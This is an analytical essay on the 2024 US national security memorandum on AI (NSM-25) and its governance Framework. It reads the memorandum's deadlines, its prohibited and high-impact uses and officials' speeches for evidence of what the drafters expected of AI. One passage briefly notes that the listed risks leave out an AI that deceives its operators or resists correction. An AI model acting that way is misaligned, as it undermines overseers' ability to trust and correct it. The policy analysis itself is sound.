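| 180 | 22 April 2025 | 10 | Tests of two frontier models; testing guidance and benchmarks; first nuclear evaluations; studies of talent and competitiveness |
| 210 | 22 May 2025 | 2 | Plan for classified biological and chemical tests; advice on procurement rules |
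| 240 | 21 June 2025 | 1 | Use of AI and supercomputers for biosecurity |
| 270 | 21 July 2025 | 4 | First yearly reports to the president; pilot site for biological and chemical tests |
| 365 | 24 October 2025 | 1 | First yearly report on combining agencies' AI systems |
| 540 | 17 April 2026 | 1 | Guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research |

Trump took office on 20 January 2025, 88 days after Biden signed the memorandum. Only the procurement group and the coordination group were due by then. The other 28 deadlines, all set at 90 days or later, fell to the new administration.

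The order of the memorandum's deadlines is only weak evidence about whether its drafters thought a decisive advance was months away. If they had thought so, they might have tried to finish the most important work while Biden was still president, but they gave the two earliest deadlines to committees. The evidence is weak because an agency can set up a committee in a month, while a secure laboratory for testing AI takes longer to build. The 120 days allowed for developing classified testing was also quick for a government programme.

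The slowest deadline is more informative, because the drafters allowed almost eighteen months for guidance on biological and chemical research done by computer, a field in which they thought AI might be dangerous. If training computation grew fourfold a year, the largest training runs would be using nearly eight times as much by the time the guidance was due. The schedule fits an expectation of slow or moderate gains from that growth better than a belief that AI would be transforming biology within a few years, though the drafters may have allowed so long because the subject was difficult and involved many agencies.

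Seven departments and other bodies also had to report to the president on their taskings within 270 days and then every year for at least five more years, until at least July 2030. The coordination group's yearly reports would run until October 2030. Both periods extend past late 2029, the cut-off for reading (b), transformative AI within about five years. The drafters apparently expected the same agencies to still be reporting yearly on procurement and training in 2030. But government reporting requirements often use round numbers like five years, and this one may have been chosen without considering the state of AI in 2030.

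### What each tasking needs in order to make sense

Many of the memorandum's taskings would have been nearly as useful even if AI had stopped improving on the day Biden signed it. The table sorts the main taskings by the minimum AI progress needed to justify them.

| Tasking | Least progress that justifies it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and training staff; faster visas for specialists | None | Agencies were making little use of the models that existed |
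| Simpler procurement | None | Companies new to government work had trouble selling it existing models |
| Protection against foreign spies | None | Existing models were already costly to recreate |
| Rules and cybersecurity for agencies' own AI | None | Existing models already made errors and could leak data |
| Government computing facilities for frontier AI | Continued scaling | Larger models need larger facilities |
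| Faster permits for data centres and power lines | Continued scaling | Existing models needed much less new power |
| Pilot project on training across several sites | Continued scaling | The method is most useful when one site is too small |
| Permanent testing of frontier models | Continued improvement | New models might have new dangerous abilities |

The boundary between the two levels is blurry. New data centres would have kept part of their value even if models had stopped improving, because more people would have used the models and each answer takes computation. The order on government computing was also cautious. It required agencies to "consider the applicability" of large-scale AI when planning facilities, and to build for frontier AI "where appropriate".

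None of the tasks assigned in the public text depends on transformative AI arriving soon. The test for automated AI development comes closest, but it requires few resources, and a negative result would also be useful. The order on permits also comes close, because AI might need an enormous amount of power. But Biden set no deadline and no target for new power, and companies would want the permits even if they expected only a few more years of growth.

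Some orders even suggest the opposite. Section 4.1 required agencies to consider scholarships for people who agree to work for the government afterwards. A student who started a four-year degree in the autumn of 2025 would graduate in 2029. Officials who expected machines to be doing most analytical work by then would hardly have chosen such a slow way to get AI specialists, even if they wanted more of them in the meantime.

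### Steps the memorandum left out

The orders that Biden did not give are evidence too, provided that he could have given them. Someone who expected transformative AI within five years might have wanted at least some of the following:

- compulsory testing of the most powerful models before release;
- a large government programme to build or buy frontier AI;
- a plan for running intelligence agencies after AI had taken over most of their analysts' work;
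- talks with China on limits to the most dangerous kinds of AI;
- a plan for what the government would do if a model could automate AI research.

NSM-25 contains none of these. The closest it comes to the talks is requiring the State Department's strategy on international norms to include guidance on engaging with competitors. Sam Bresnick of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that the memorandum does not specify any military applications of the most advanced models. Drafters who believed that AI would soon decide wars would probably have named some, at least in general terms.

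Officials told CSIS that early Cold War papers on nuclear and space technology had directly inspired NSM-25. In one such paper, NSC-68, President Truman's advisers recommended a massive build-up of nuclear and conventional arms in 1950. Allen and Goldston noted that NSM-25 proposes no such build-up. Its drafters asked for far less, although they had an example of how a government responds to a technology it thinks may determine its survival.

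There are good explanations for this that don't depend on the drafters' beliefs about AI. A president can't create a large programme without money from Congress, and a CSIS analysis read the memorandum's instruction to "coordinate" work on permits as an admission that much of the power lay with Congress, the states and local governments. Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET warned that the AI Safety Institute also lacked significant funding and staff, and counted eight dated deliverables for which it was wholly or partly responsible. The drafters also had a limited remit from the 2023 order and were writing for a president with three months left in office.

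These explanations account for the missing programme better than for the missing plan. Compulsory testing falls in between. In 2023 Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make companies report on their models. He therefore had some power to compel them, though forcing them to hand over unreleased models might have needed a new law. A plan for the day a model could automate AI research would have required no new law and little money. Biden could have ordered one in a sentence giving an agency 180 days to write it. If the drafters believed that a model was likely to automate AI research by 2029, it is hard to explain why they did not ask for a plan, unless they did so in the classified annex.

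## What the governance framework assumed AI could do

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), the companion document to NSM-25, covered what American agencies might do with AI themselves, whereas the memorandum's testing orders covered what anyone might do with a powerful model. The twelve-page framework listed particular uses that agencies had to avoid or control. Each entry suggests what the drafters thought AI could do, or at least what they thought an official might try to make it do.

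### The four parts

The Framework covers AI that is part of a national security system. Other government uses came under *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), which the Office of Management and Budget issued in March 2024. In section 4.2 of NSM-25, Biden required the Framework to be as consistent as possible with those civilian rules, and much of it follows their pattern.

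The first part of the framework prohibits nine uses of AI, some of them only under certain conditions, and lists seven more as "high-impact", which agencies may pursue if they take precautions. Any other use also counts as high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, rights or safety. Separate rules cover AI that affects government staff, for example in hiring and promotion.

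The second part sets twelve minimum practices for high-impact uses. Agencies had to start following these practices by 22 April 2025. They must write down the purpose, expected benefit and risks of the AI, test it in realistic conditions, and have someone outside the development team evaluate it where practicable. They must also train the operators, make named people accountable and keep monitoring the results. If the benefits do not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency should not use the AI.

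The third part requires agencies to send the national security adviser a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses. It also gives them 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer and set up a governance board. The fourth covers staff training, responsibility for mistakes and protection for whistleblowers.

The Framework's rules depend on the job an agency gives an AI, not on how capable the AI is. The words "frontier", "general-purpose" and "generative" do not appear in it. A simple program that scores people as possible terrorists falls under the same rules as the best model in the world doing the same job.

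### What the listed uses would require

A ban presupposes only that a machine could produce some answer and that somebody might act on it, so it does not show that the drafters thought AI could do the job well. The table gives a rough judgment, based on public evidence, of what each of the main uses would require.

| Use | Status | What the system would have to do | Possible in 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
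| Inferring religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone | Prohibited | Sort faces or voices into categories | Yes, however inaccurately |
| Measuring a person's emotions | Prohibited, with exceptions | Match expressions or tone of voice to labels | Yes, however inaccurately |
| Making the final decision on an asylum claim | Prohibited | Apply criteria to a file and issue a result | Yes, however badly |
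| Estimating civilian casualties before a strike | Prohibited without testing and trained oversight | Find people in images, tell fighters from civilians, predict the damage | At least in part |
| Replacing the human in critical steps of a nuclear decision | Prohibited | Interpret warnings or carry out orders | Yes, at terrible risk |
| Labelling someone a suspected terrorist | High-impact | Score a person from records | Yes |
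| Designing or managing dangerous chemical, biological or nuclear materials | High-impact | Anything from tracking stocks to designing molecules | The simpler tasks |
| Running malicious software that rewrites its own code | High-impact | Write working code for an unfamiliar target, unsupervised | Only crudely |
| Producing finished intelligence with AI alone | High-impact; prohibited without a warning where readers need one | Select evidence, interpret it and write it up | For narrow reports |

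Several of the entries concern rights rather than technology. Under M-24-10, agencies could use AI to detect emotions if they took precautions. The Framework bans this except for a "lawful and justified reason", such as supporting the health of staff who consent. The stricter rule need not reflect an expectation that the software would improve.

The entry that sounds most futuristic, on nuclear weapons, restated earlier policy. It prohibits agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense published almost the same sentence in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the entry is very weak evidence of what officials thought of the models of 2024. The prohibition also doesn't assume that AI is capable,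 since a simple alarm wired to a launch system would remove the human too.

The casualty entry has a similar history. Its requirement for testing within "well-defined uses" and across a system's whole life closely follows ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. Some of the technology already existed. The military had been using Project Maven, which finds objects in drone and satellite images, since early 2018. Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, said in a speech about Maven's successor at the agency that nothing in targeting was more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants. According to Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, a team of 20 using Maven tools had matched the efficiency of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq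 war.

Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human input, are on neither list. The Framework leaves them to a Department of Defense directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces receive them. Exceptions include supervised systems that shoot down missiles attacking a base.

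That directive does not apply to cyberweapons, which helps to explain the Framework's entry on malicious software. The entry covers software that lets AI write or rewrite code "automatically and without human oversight" in ways that risk unintended behaviour, let the software spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure. Computer worms have spread without human direction since the 1980s, so the new element is the AI's ability to change the code. In 2024 a program could have requested new code from a language model and run the output. The hacking tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested that doing this reliably against a defended network was harder.

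This entry looks further ahead than any other in the Framework. The Framework lists the practice as high-impact but does not ban it, so it seems to assume that an American agency might want to do it. But the practice is an extension of existing hacking tools, and expecting a few more years of progress would have been reason enough to include it. The entry therefore supports reading (a), continued progress, over reading (b), transformative AI within about five years.

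The framework classes the use of AI as the sole means of producing and distributing finished intelligence analysis as high-impact, and prohibits it without enough warning for readers to recognise it. How capable the AI must be depends on the report. Counting aircraft on a runway requires software that recognises aircraft, while explaining why a government moved them there requires knowledge of its politics and a sense of which sources to trust.

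The narrower kind soon became routine. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*, an account of a talk Whitworth gave in mid-2025, reports that NGA had started putting a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), on AI-generated products. A further code tells readers whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product or did both. Whitworth said presidents and commanders needed to know this so they could ask more questions. In their rule on warnings, the drafters had anticipated a practice that was only months away, though it had grown out of almost a decade of work on image recognition.

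### Unreliable tools and powerful ones

Section 4.2(c) of the memorandum lists nine risks from agencies' own use of AI: danger to life or property, loss of privacy, discrimination, inappropriate use, lack of transparency, lack of accountability, data spillage, poor performance, and deliberate manipulation and misuse. Most of these risks can arise with a mediocre system.

Poor performance could mean that a model trained on satellite pictures of deserts misreads a snowy coast. Inappropriate use means that operators don't understand what a system can and cannot do. Deliberate manipulation means that foreign states or others might corrupt a system's results or extract secrets from it. This risk is largely separate from the concern elsewhere in NSM-25 that someone could use a model to build weapons.

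Data spillage happens when a system reveals what it learned in training. If an agency trains a model on classified reports and then runs it on a less secure network, a user without clearance might be able to extract some of the reports' contents. This was a practical concern because by May 2025, according to Whitworth, NGA was starting to train "the best industry models" on its own reporting.

Automation bias, which the Framework mentions under lack of accountability, is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. A better system can make it worse. Suppose a program labels 1,000 images a day. Analysts will keep checking its work if it gets 200 wrong, but they may stop if it gets only five wrong, and then all five errors will go into reports. The Framework requires agencies to guard against this overreliance through training and other measures.

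None of the nine risks specifically involves an AI that deceives its operators, resists correction or pursues a goal nobody gave it. Yet the AI Safety Institute's tests under section 3.3 were to cover autonomous malicious behaviour and automated AI development. The government's main worry appears to be faulty software in section 4.2 and the Framework, but overly capable software in section 3.3.

The best explanation is that the two parts dealt with different problems. Under Section 3.3(d), the institute's duties did not include evaluating AI for the government's own national security use. That was the job of the agencies that wanted to use it, under the Framework. The two worries are also compatible, since the same model might help a chemist make a nerve agent and invent a source for an intelligence report. The Framework also had to stay close to M-24-10, so it inherited that memo's concerns,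 which were mainly about inaccurate, unreliable and discriminatory results.

The boundary was not exact. Section 3.3(i) directed agencies to reconsider how they protect secrets because AI had "demonstrated the capacity to extract previously inaccessible insight" from redacted and anonymised data. For an agency that publishes redacted documents, this risk comes from AI working well.

The Framework's minimum practices assume that AI has a stated purpose, an operator trained for that purpose, and a person who is accountable for the result. These assumptions suit a program that answers questions or labels pictures, but they suit an AI agent much less well if it works for weeks on a broad goal and decides its own steps. They also fit poorly with the "shared, multi-purpose AI capability" of section 1(g), since an agency that used one model for fifty high-impact purposes might have to write fifty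 assessments.

So the Framework did assume a way of using AI in which people still made the important decisions. This is only weak evidence against reading (b), because someone who expected far more powerful AI would have had even more reason to insist on human control. Such expectations were known in the agencies. An undated NGA article on the agency's preparations for generative AI mentions experts who thought AI surpassing human intelligence might emerge within a couple of years. But the Framework contains no special rules for such systems.

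### How the rules could change

Section 4.2(d) requires the government's AI policies to "keep pace with evolving technology". Changes to the Framework went mainly through the Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, a group of second-ranking officials from the main security departments, which had to approve the Framework, review it periodically and decide whether it needed adjusting. Neither document sets an interval for these reviews, although MeriTalk's *White House Unveils AI Guidance for National Security, Bolstering AISI* reported that the White House promised regular updates.

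Department heads could act sooner, because the Framework required them to add prohibited or high-impact uses to the lists as needed. They had to publish the additions, except any that had to stay classified. The Framework did not give them the power to remove entries. Department heads also had to review their own guidance every year, and the national security adviser had to hold a yearly meeting to make the departments' guidance more consistent.

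A chief AI officer could waive one or more of the minimum practices, but none of the prohibitions, for a particular system. A waiver lasted up to a year and could be renewed. The officer had to find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, seriously obstruct critical work, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The department head and the national security adviser had to be told within three days, and the public would learn only the yearly totals.

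These arrangements work whether AI improves quickly, slowly or not at all, as one would expect if the drafters had no forecast, as in reading (c). They include no rule that takes effect when a model gains a certain ability. For example, they don't require a special review of systems that can work unsupervised for a week. The drafters relied on officials to notice such changes and respond.

### Adopting a new model for intelligence analysis

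Suppose that in May 2025 an intelligence agency wants to use a newly released general-purpose model to read reports on a foreign naval base and draft assessments of what is happening there.

Its lawyers must first decide which rules apply. Intelligence work of this kind runs on a national security system, so the Framework governs it. M-24-10 had excused intelligence agencies from reviewing how their uses of AI affect rights and safety, as the law firm Mintz's *OMB Issues Guidance* (2024) noted, but the Framework requires them to carry out a separate review. This step can be contentious in other cases. OMB (2024), replying to comments on a draft of M-24-10, recorded fears that agencies would use a trivial security purpose to escape the civilian rules.

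The agency can then try the model before buying it, for example by giving it 200 old files on events whose outcome the agency knows. The Framework exempts such trials if their only purpose is to decide on a purchase and the agency is not already using the model in its operations. The AI Safety Institute has no say in the purchase, but NSM-25 requires the agency to send the institute the results of any safety tests in the trial within 30 days.

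The agency then has to check each planned use against the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses. Summarising reports on a naval base is on neither list. Using the same model to judge the base commander's emotional state from a video would be prohibited without a lawful and justified reason. Using it to identify which of his visitors are likely terrorists would be high-impact if the answer could affect their safety or freedom.

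Drafting assessments is harder to classify. If an analyst uses the model to find documents, then reads them and writes the assessment, the use probably isn't high-impact, though the Framework encourages the agency to follow the minimum practices anyway. If the model's draft goes straight to readers, the use is high-impact and the draft needs a warning. The Framework doesn't specify how much human work is enough, so it's unclear how to classify a draft that an analyst skims for two minutes and signs. As models improve and analysts find fewer mistakes, they may gradually go from writing assessments themselves to skimming and signing the model's drafts, without anyone deciding to change which rules apply.

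If the agency treats the use as high-impact, it has to explain why the model is better suited to the task than the alternatives. It probably cannot inspect the developer's training data, so it must get a sufficient description of the data. Then it has to test the model in realistic conditions. If 6 of 200 test drafts contain a claim that no document supports, the error rate is 3 per cent. The Framework sets no pass mark, so the agency might accept that rate for a weekly summary that an analyst checks but reject it for a warning of an imminent attack.

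The agency can use the model once its analysts have been trained and, where practicable, an independent evaluation has been done. It then adds the use to its yearly inventory and keeps monitoring the results. In a crisis, the chief AI officer can waive the independent evaluation, but not the warning on reports that the model produced alone.

Six months later the developer releases a much better version. Under M-24-10, a civilian agency would have to review a high-risk use at least once a year and after any significant modification, with new tests each time. The Framework calls only for regular monitoring and testing, and for human reviews "at appropriate intervals". An agency could reasonably treat the new version as new AI and start again, but the text doesn't clearly require it. This omission is surprising because the leading models were changing every few months.

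The better version would also pass most of these steps more easily, because it would make fewer errors in testing and offer larger benefits to weigh against its risks. If it had also become better at writing malware, tests of its ability to draft naval assessments would be unlikely to show it. The AI Safety Institute and the agencies running classified tests were responsible for finding that out.

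## How officials explained the memorandum in late 2024

Over seven weeks in late 2024, White House officials explained NSM-25 to reporters, military students and policy specialists. They could speak more freely than the drafters had written. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said AI might bring one of the biggest technological shifts in history before 2030, a possibility the memorandum never mentions, though he did not say he expected it.

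### The press call and the fact sheet

On 23 October, the day before publication, two senior officials briefed reporters on condition of anonymity. According to the White House transcript, one said the administration's approach to AI was "rooted in the premise" that the capabilities of frontier AI were "poised to shape geopolitical, military, and intelligence competition".

This premise is more modest than it sounds. The official was talking about capabilities that language models had already produced, so the premise could be true even if the models never improved and rival states only learned to use them. A technology can also shape competition between states without changing much else. Spy satellites, for example, shaped the Cold War by letting each side count the other's missiles, but they didn't change most people's work.

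The official also tied frontier AI to transformers and large language models. Section 7 of the White House text, however, defines a frontier AI model by its generality and performance, not by how it works. A general-purpose system that used a completely different design and outperformed every transformer would be a frontier AI model under section 7 but not under the official's description. CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, an outside analysis, also described the memorandum's frontier AI as based on transformers. The difference hardly mattered in 2024, when the leading models were transformers, but anyone who relied on the call would wrongly think the definition committed the government to a particular method.

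Much of the call was about using AI sooner. The officials named cybersecurity, counter-intelligence and logistics as clear applications, and warned that failing to adopt AI could expose the country to "strategic surprise" by rivals such as China. When a reporter raised the unreliability of commercial models, one official answered that agencies were still running pilots and experiments. The other said experiments would help "tease out" which missions suited which systems. They also presented the Framework's prohibitions as a way to speed up adoption, because staff who don't know what the rules allow tend not to experiment.

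None of this depended on what officials expected of AI in 2030. An agency that doesn't know whether a model is better at planning fuel deliveries or at finding flaws in software has good reason to try both. Officials who privately expected transformative AI might also have begun with pilots, so the answer is only slight evidence against reading (b), transformative AI within about five years.

The White House published its fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), the next morning. Its "fundamental premise" was that advances in frontier AI "will have significant implications" for security and diplomacy "in the near future". The word "will" is firmer than any wording about future capabilities in section 1 of the memorandum, where AI "may" become more powerful and "could" transform the national security mission.

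The sentence does not specify which advances it means. If it means advances that developers had already made, it is a prediction about adoption. For example, a navy that had not yet tried 2024 models on its maintenance records might soon do so and find faults earlier. If it means advances still to come, it assumes that progress would continue, as in reading (a). Either way, "significant" is an easy standard to meet. A model that found software flaws twice as fast as before would have significant implications for the National Security Agency even if hardly anyone else noticed.

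In the same document, the White House argued that AI was "moving too fast" for the government to rely only on a few large firms. It was defending the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives universities, small businesses and others access to computing power. Such a programme takes years to pay off, because researchers have to win computing time, run their studies and publish them. Using the speed of AI to justify such a slow investment makes more sense if the field keeps changing for many years than if a decisive breakthrough is months away.

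### Sullivan's speech at the National Defense University

Sullivan presented the memorandum on 24 October to students of the National War College, the officers and officials who would have to carry it out. His explanation deserves more weight than the anonymous briefing because the 2023 order made him, as national security adviser, jointly responsible for preparing the memorandum.

Sullivan said AI differed from earlier technological leaps, such as electrification, nuclear weapons, space flight and the Internet, because it was developing faster, its future was much less certain, and private companies were leading it. CSIS later wrote that he had compared AI to nuclear and space technology, but he mentioned them mainly to contrast them with AI.

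He illustrated the speed with protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's three-dimensional shape, which helps scientists understand how it interacts with other molecules. He said that up to 2018, people had found the structures of about 150,000 proteins, sometimes after years of work. By 2022 Google DeepMind had released predicted structures for hundreds of millions, nearly every protein known to science, which was more than a thousandfold increase in four years. He asked his audience to imagine the same pace in the sciences that affected their own work, such as nuclear physics, rocketry and stealth.

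The example shows how fast AI can advance in one field, but protein folding suited AI unusually well. DeepMind's program could learn from known protein structures, and researchers could check its predictions against newly discovered ones. Rocket designers have far fewer examples to learn from, and a full test may require a launch. DeepMind's program was also built for a single task, and NSM-25 mostly leaves out that kind of AI. The program's success was therefore weak evidence about how quickly general-purpose models would improve.

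Sullivan then said that an AI application the government was working on "could look fundamentally different six weeks from now". At that pace, an application could have changed once before the agencies' chief AI officers had to form their coordination group, on day 45, and twelve times before the guidance on computer-based biological research was due, on day 540. The memorandum's schedule would have made little sense if he had meant that everything about AI would change that often.

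He more likely meant that a new model can upend a particular project at short notice. Suppose a team spends the summer building a program to summarise intercepted messages in Persian, and in September a company releases a general-purpose model that does it better without special preparation. The team has to change its plans completely, even though the new model may be only slightly better than the one before it. His claim was about applications, and he qualified it with "could".

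### The spectrum from exponential growth to a plateau

In the speech, Sullivan said he had asked scientists, company heads, engineers and civil society advocates what to expect next, and that their answers formed a spectrum.

At one end, some experts thought the AI revolution had barely begun. They expected capabilities to keep growing exponentially, "building on themselves", and thought this could happen "well within this decade". If they were right, he said, the country could be "on the cusp" of one of the biggest technological changes in history. At the other end, experts thought AI had reached a plateau or soon would, or at least that progress would slow considerably. They still thought AI would matter, but expected the most important work for the foreseeable future to be applying existing capabilities.

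The fast end of this spectrum is close to reading (b). A shift that large well within the decade would come before the end of 2029, and capabilities that build on themselves sound like AI helping to develop better AI. So the official who oversaw the memorandum knew of the idea that transformative AI might be close, and took it seriously enough to explain it to military students on the day of publication. But he attributed the idea to other people, gave no probability for it, and spent about as long on the opposite view.

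He did not choose between them. He called the degree of uncertainty "unprecedented" and said he had to make sure the government was "ready for every scenario along the spectrum", wherever AI was headed in "2025, 2027, 2030, and beyond". He gave those years as dates by which the government had to be ready, and did not predict what AI would be able to do in any of them. This almost exactly describes reading (c), in which the drafters had no forecast.

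The speech is also more balanced than the memorandum about whether AI progress will continue. Section 1(e) gives four reasons to think it might and does not mention a plateau, so someone who read only that paragraph might think the government was counting on continued progress, as in reading (a). Sullivan presented the same policy as preparation for either continued progress or a plateau.

He did, however, take a position on AI's importance. He agreed with Biden that the next ten years would bring more technological change than the last fifty, and thought that probably no other technology would be more critical to national security in the years ahead. He said AI had already brought some change to logistics, the search for software flaws and the analysis of intelligence. He also saw change "looming on the horizon" in how the military trains and fights, and expected other changes whose form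 and timing nobody could predict. He was most confident about what AI could already do, much as in section 1.

The private sector's lead made forecasting harder. According to Sullivan, the government had played an early and critical part in major technologies for most of the last 80 years, but companies had driven the recent progress in AI. Officials therefore had to rely on people outside the government for much of their information about what was coming, and those people disagreed. By January 2025, Sullivan was predicting in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) "a new model of relationship" between government and companies because of "the sheer capability in the hands of a private actor".

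He was much less tentative about electricity. He said "one thing is for certain": the country would risk falling behind unless it built more infrastructure for AI "in the next few years". He wanted to add "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power" to the grid. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In the CSIS explainer, Allen and Goldston put the country's entire generating capacity at 1,250 gigawatts, so adding 50 would increase it by 4 per cent and adding 300 by 24 per cent. They noted that the United States had not expanded its infrastructure on the larger of these scales so quickly for many decades.

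This number appears only in the speech, since the memorandum's order on faster permits set no target.

### Buchanan's conversation at CSIS

Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, discussed NSM-25 with Gregory Allen at CSIS on 9 December 2024, 42 days before the administration ended. In the transcript, *U.S. Priorities for Domestic and International AI Governance* (CSIS, 2024), Allen placed the memorandum in the tradition of early Cold War papers on nuclear weapons and space, and described it as "wrestling openly with what might come of things like AGI".

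Buchanan did not take up that description. He said the memorandum was about general-purpose systems that could do more than one task, "without getting into the AGI discussion". The public memorandum indeed never mentions AGI. A little later he said that such systems had tremendous value for national security "even if they're not general intelligence". This is the clearest statement by an official at the time that the policy did not depend on AGI. A model that can translate documents, search archives and write short programs is useful to an intelligence agency even if it lacks general intelligence.

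He did not say that AGI was far off. He may have avoided the subject because it was controversial and, with six weeks left in office, he had little to gain from starting an argument about it.

Buchanan also explained why the drafters had written about a paradigm shift. He imagined a Defense Department official replying that the department had been doing AI for decades and used supervised learning all the time. In supervised learning, a program learns from thousands of examples that people have labeled, such as pictures marked "tank" or "truck", and then labels new ones. Buchanan thought the official would be correct, but that the department also had to keep up with large general-purpose models. The drafters therefore meant the passage in section 1(d) partly for agencies that believed they already had AI, to make clear that the field had changed since they bought their systems. This was already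 true in 2024, regardless of how AI developed afterward.

### Whether the memorandum puts AI on a par with earlier technologies

When Allen made the comparison with nuclear weapons and space, Buchanan went further, replying that "we explicitly say" in the memorandum that AI is "on par with those previous ones".

The public text does not say this explicitly. The drafters came close in three places of the White House version:

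- In section 1(b), they listed earlier technologies such as radar and nuclear propulsion, but did not rank AI against any of them.
- In section 1(c), they called AI "an era-defining technology", without comparing it to another one.
- In section 5(a), they mentioned agreements to stop the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and the rules behind the Internet. They wrote that AI, "like these precedents", would require new global norms.

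Only the last passage mentions nuclear weapons, and it compares the need for international rules, not the power of the technologies. Civil aviation also needed international rules, so this need doesn't imply that a technology is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Buchanan's claim fairly summarizes the impression that the three passages give together, but the word "explicitly" is wrong.

He also overstated what the memorandum said about funding. He said it stated "very explicitly" that AI was the first revolutionary technology the Defense Department had not funded. Section 1(d) said only that the recent shift had happened "mostly outside of Government" and that much of the computing power and expertise was in the private sector. It did not mention who had funded earlier technologies. Sullivan was more careful, noting that the Defense Department and other agencies had funded a large share of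 AI research in the twentieth century.

Buchanan's sentence would not have supported reading (b) even if it had appeared in the memorandum. His list of comparable technologies included radar and missiles, which changed warfare but not most people's work. It also included the microprocessor, which is a better candidate for a transformative technology, but its effects took decades to spread.

### Why urgency does not reveal a forecast

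Sullivan expressed great urgency but refused to make predictions. These two positions can be consistent, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose AI progress will be either fast or slow. Preparing for fast progress costs 1 either way. Fast progress causes damage of 20 if the government has not prepared, and none if it has. The units could be billions of dollars, but only the ratio matters.

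Without preparation, the expected loss is 20 times the chance of fast progress. Preparing is worthwhile when that exceeds 1, so the break-even chance is 1 in 20, or 5 per cent.

| Chance of fast progress | Expected cost without preparing | Cost of preparing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 1 | Not preparing |
| 5% | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| 10% | 2 | 1 | Preparing |
| 60% | 12 | 1 | Preparing |

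An official who puts the chance at 10 per cent would give the same order as one who puts it at 60 per cent. They might also sound equally urgent, because preparations that arrive too late are useless either way. Someone who hears the order can infer only that the official puts the chance above 5 per cent.

In practice the listener can infer even less, because they don't know the official's other estimates. If preparation prevents only half the damage, the break-even chance doubles from 5 to 10 per cent. If the official instead fears damage of 100 rather than 20, it falls from 5 to 1 per cent. Someone who thinks fast progress is very unlikely but potentially disastrous may therefore work harder to prepare than someone who thinks it is likely but manageable.

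Some measures made sense however likely rapid AI progress was. The experts at the slow end of Sullivan's spectrum thought that the main task was applying the AI that already existed. If they were right, agencies would still need trained staff and simpler procurement, and the government would lose little by having prepared. Most of what Sullivan urged fits this description, including putting the best systems to use soon after companies develop them. His warning that the country could have "the best team" and still lose by not fielding it was about failing to use the AI it already had.

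The example leaves out the damage an agency could do if it prepared for fast progress by rushing an unreliable model into service. Sullivan answered that safety rules would let agencies move faster, as safety standards had once let trains run faster. That may be true where uncertainty about the rules is the main obstacle, but an agency still needs time to test a model properly.

### The objection from the power build-out

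This reasoning works for cheap preparations but less well for expensive ones that might be wasted, such as the tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of power Sullivan called for. If AI progress stalled in 2026, companies might not need most of the new data centres, and investors could be left with power plants that had too few customers.

With the damage from being unprepared still at 20 but the power build-out costing 8, the build-out is worthwhile only if the chance of fast progress is above 40 per cent (8 divided by 20). Someone who supports building on that scale seems to be betting on fast progress. Sullivan's "One thing is for certain" also fits badly with his claim to be ready for a plateau, since a plateau would make the need for hundreds of gigawatts much less certain.

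The objection has force, but there are three reasons to doubt that the power figures reveal a confident forecast.

First, new power has other uses. Buchanan said that overall American energy demand had not risen sharply in about 25 years, but that electric vehicles and new factories, as well as AI, would now need more. Suppose, in the example, that these other customers would make half the investment worthwhile if AI stalled. The net cost of building would then be 4 if progress was slow and 8 if it was fast, and the break-even chance would fall from 40 to 25 per cent.

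Another is that companies would pay for most of it. Allen told Buchanan that large AI companies planned to spend $300 billion in 2025 on data centres and energy infrastructure for AI. Buchanan replied, "Aren't you glad the government's not paying for it?" The White House itself offered meetings and faster permits. In September 2024, its senior staff brought together the heads of AI companies, chip companies, data centre builders and utilities to discuss the obstacles. A permit costs the government little, and if demand disappears, the company can decide not to build. For the government, the decision was therefore closer to the example that cost 1 than to the one that cost 8.

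The third reason is that the range is wide. "Tens or even hundreds" of gigawatts could mean 30 or 300, and a planner with a definite forecast would probably have given a narrower range. Developers can also add power in stages and stop if demand falls short.

Sullivan's remark about power still suggests he thought that demand for AI computing would very probably keep growing for several years. This is the strongest support in his speech for reading (a). It is much weaker support for reading (b), because data centres could need far more electricity just to serve hundreds of millions of people using modestly better models, without AI transforming society by 2029.

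### What officials' remarks can and cannot show

Officials' public remarks are good evidence of how the administration wanted people to read the memorandum. Sullivan told the people who would carry it out that it was a plan for many possible futures, and Buchanan told policy specialists that it did not depend on AGI. Agencies that took them at their word would have tested new models and adopted useful ones without assuming that transformative AI was close. Officials also made these remarks within seven weeks of the signing, before later progress in AI could change how they remembered their reasons. The interviews they gave after leaving office carry that risk.

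These statements are much weaker evidence of what the drafters privately believed. Many people wrote NSM-25, and Sullivan began by thanking colleagues from the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the National Security Council staff for producing it. Some may have agreed with the experts who expected exponential growth, and others with those who expected a plateau. A divided group might settle on a policy of preparing for the whole spectrum, just as one undecided person might.

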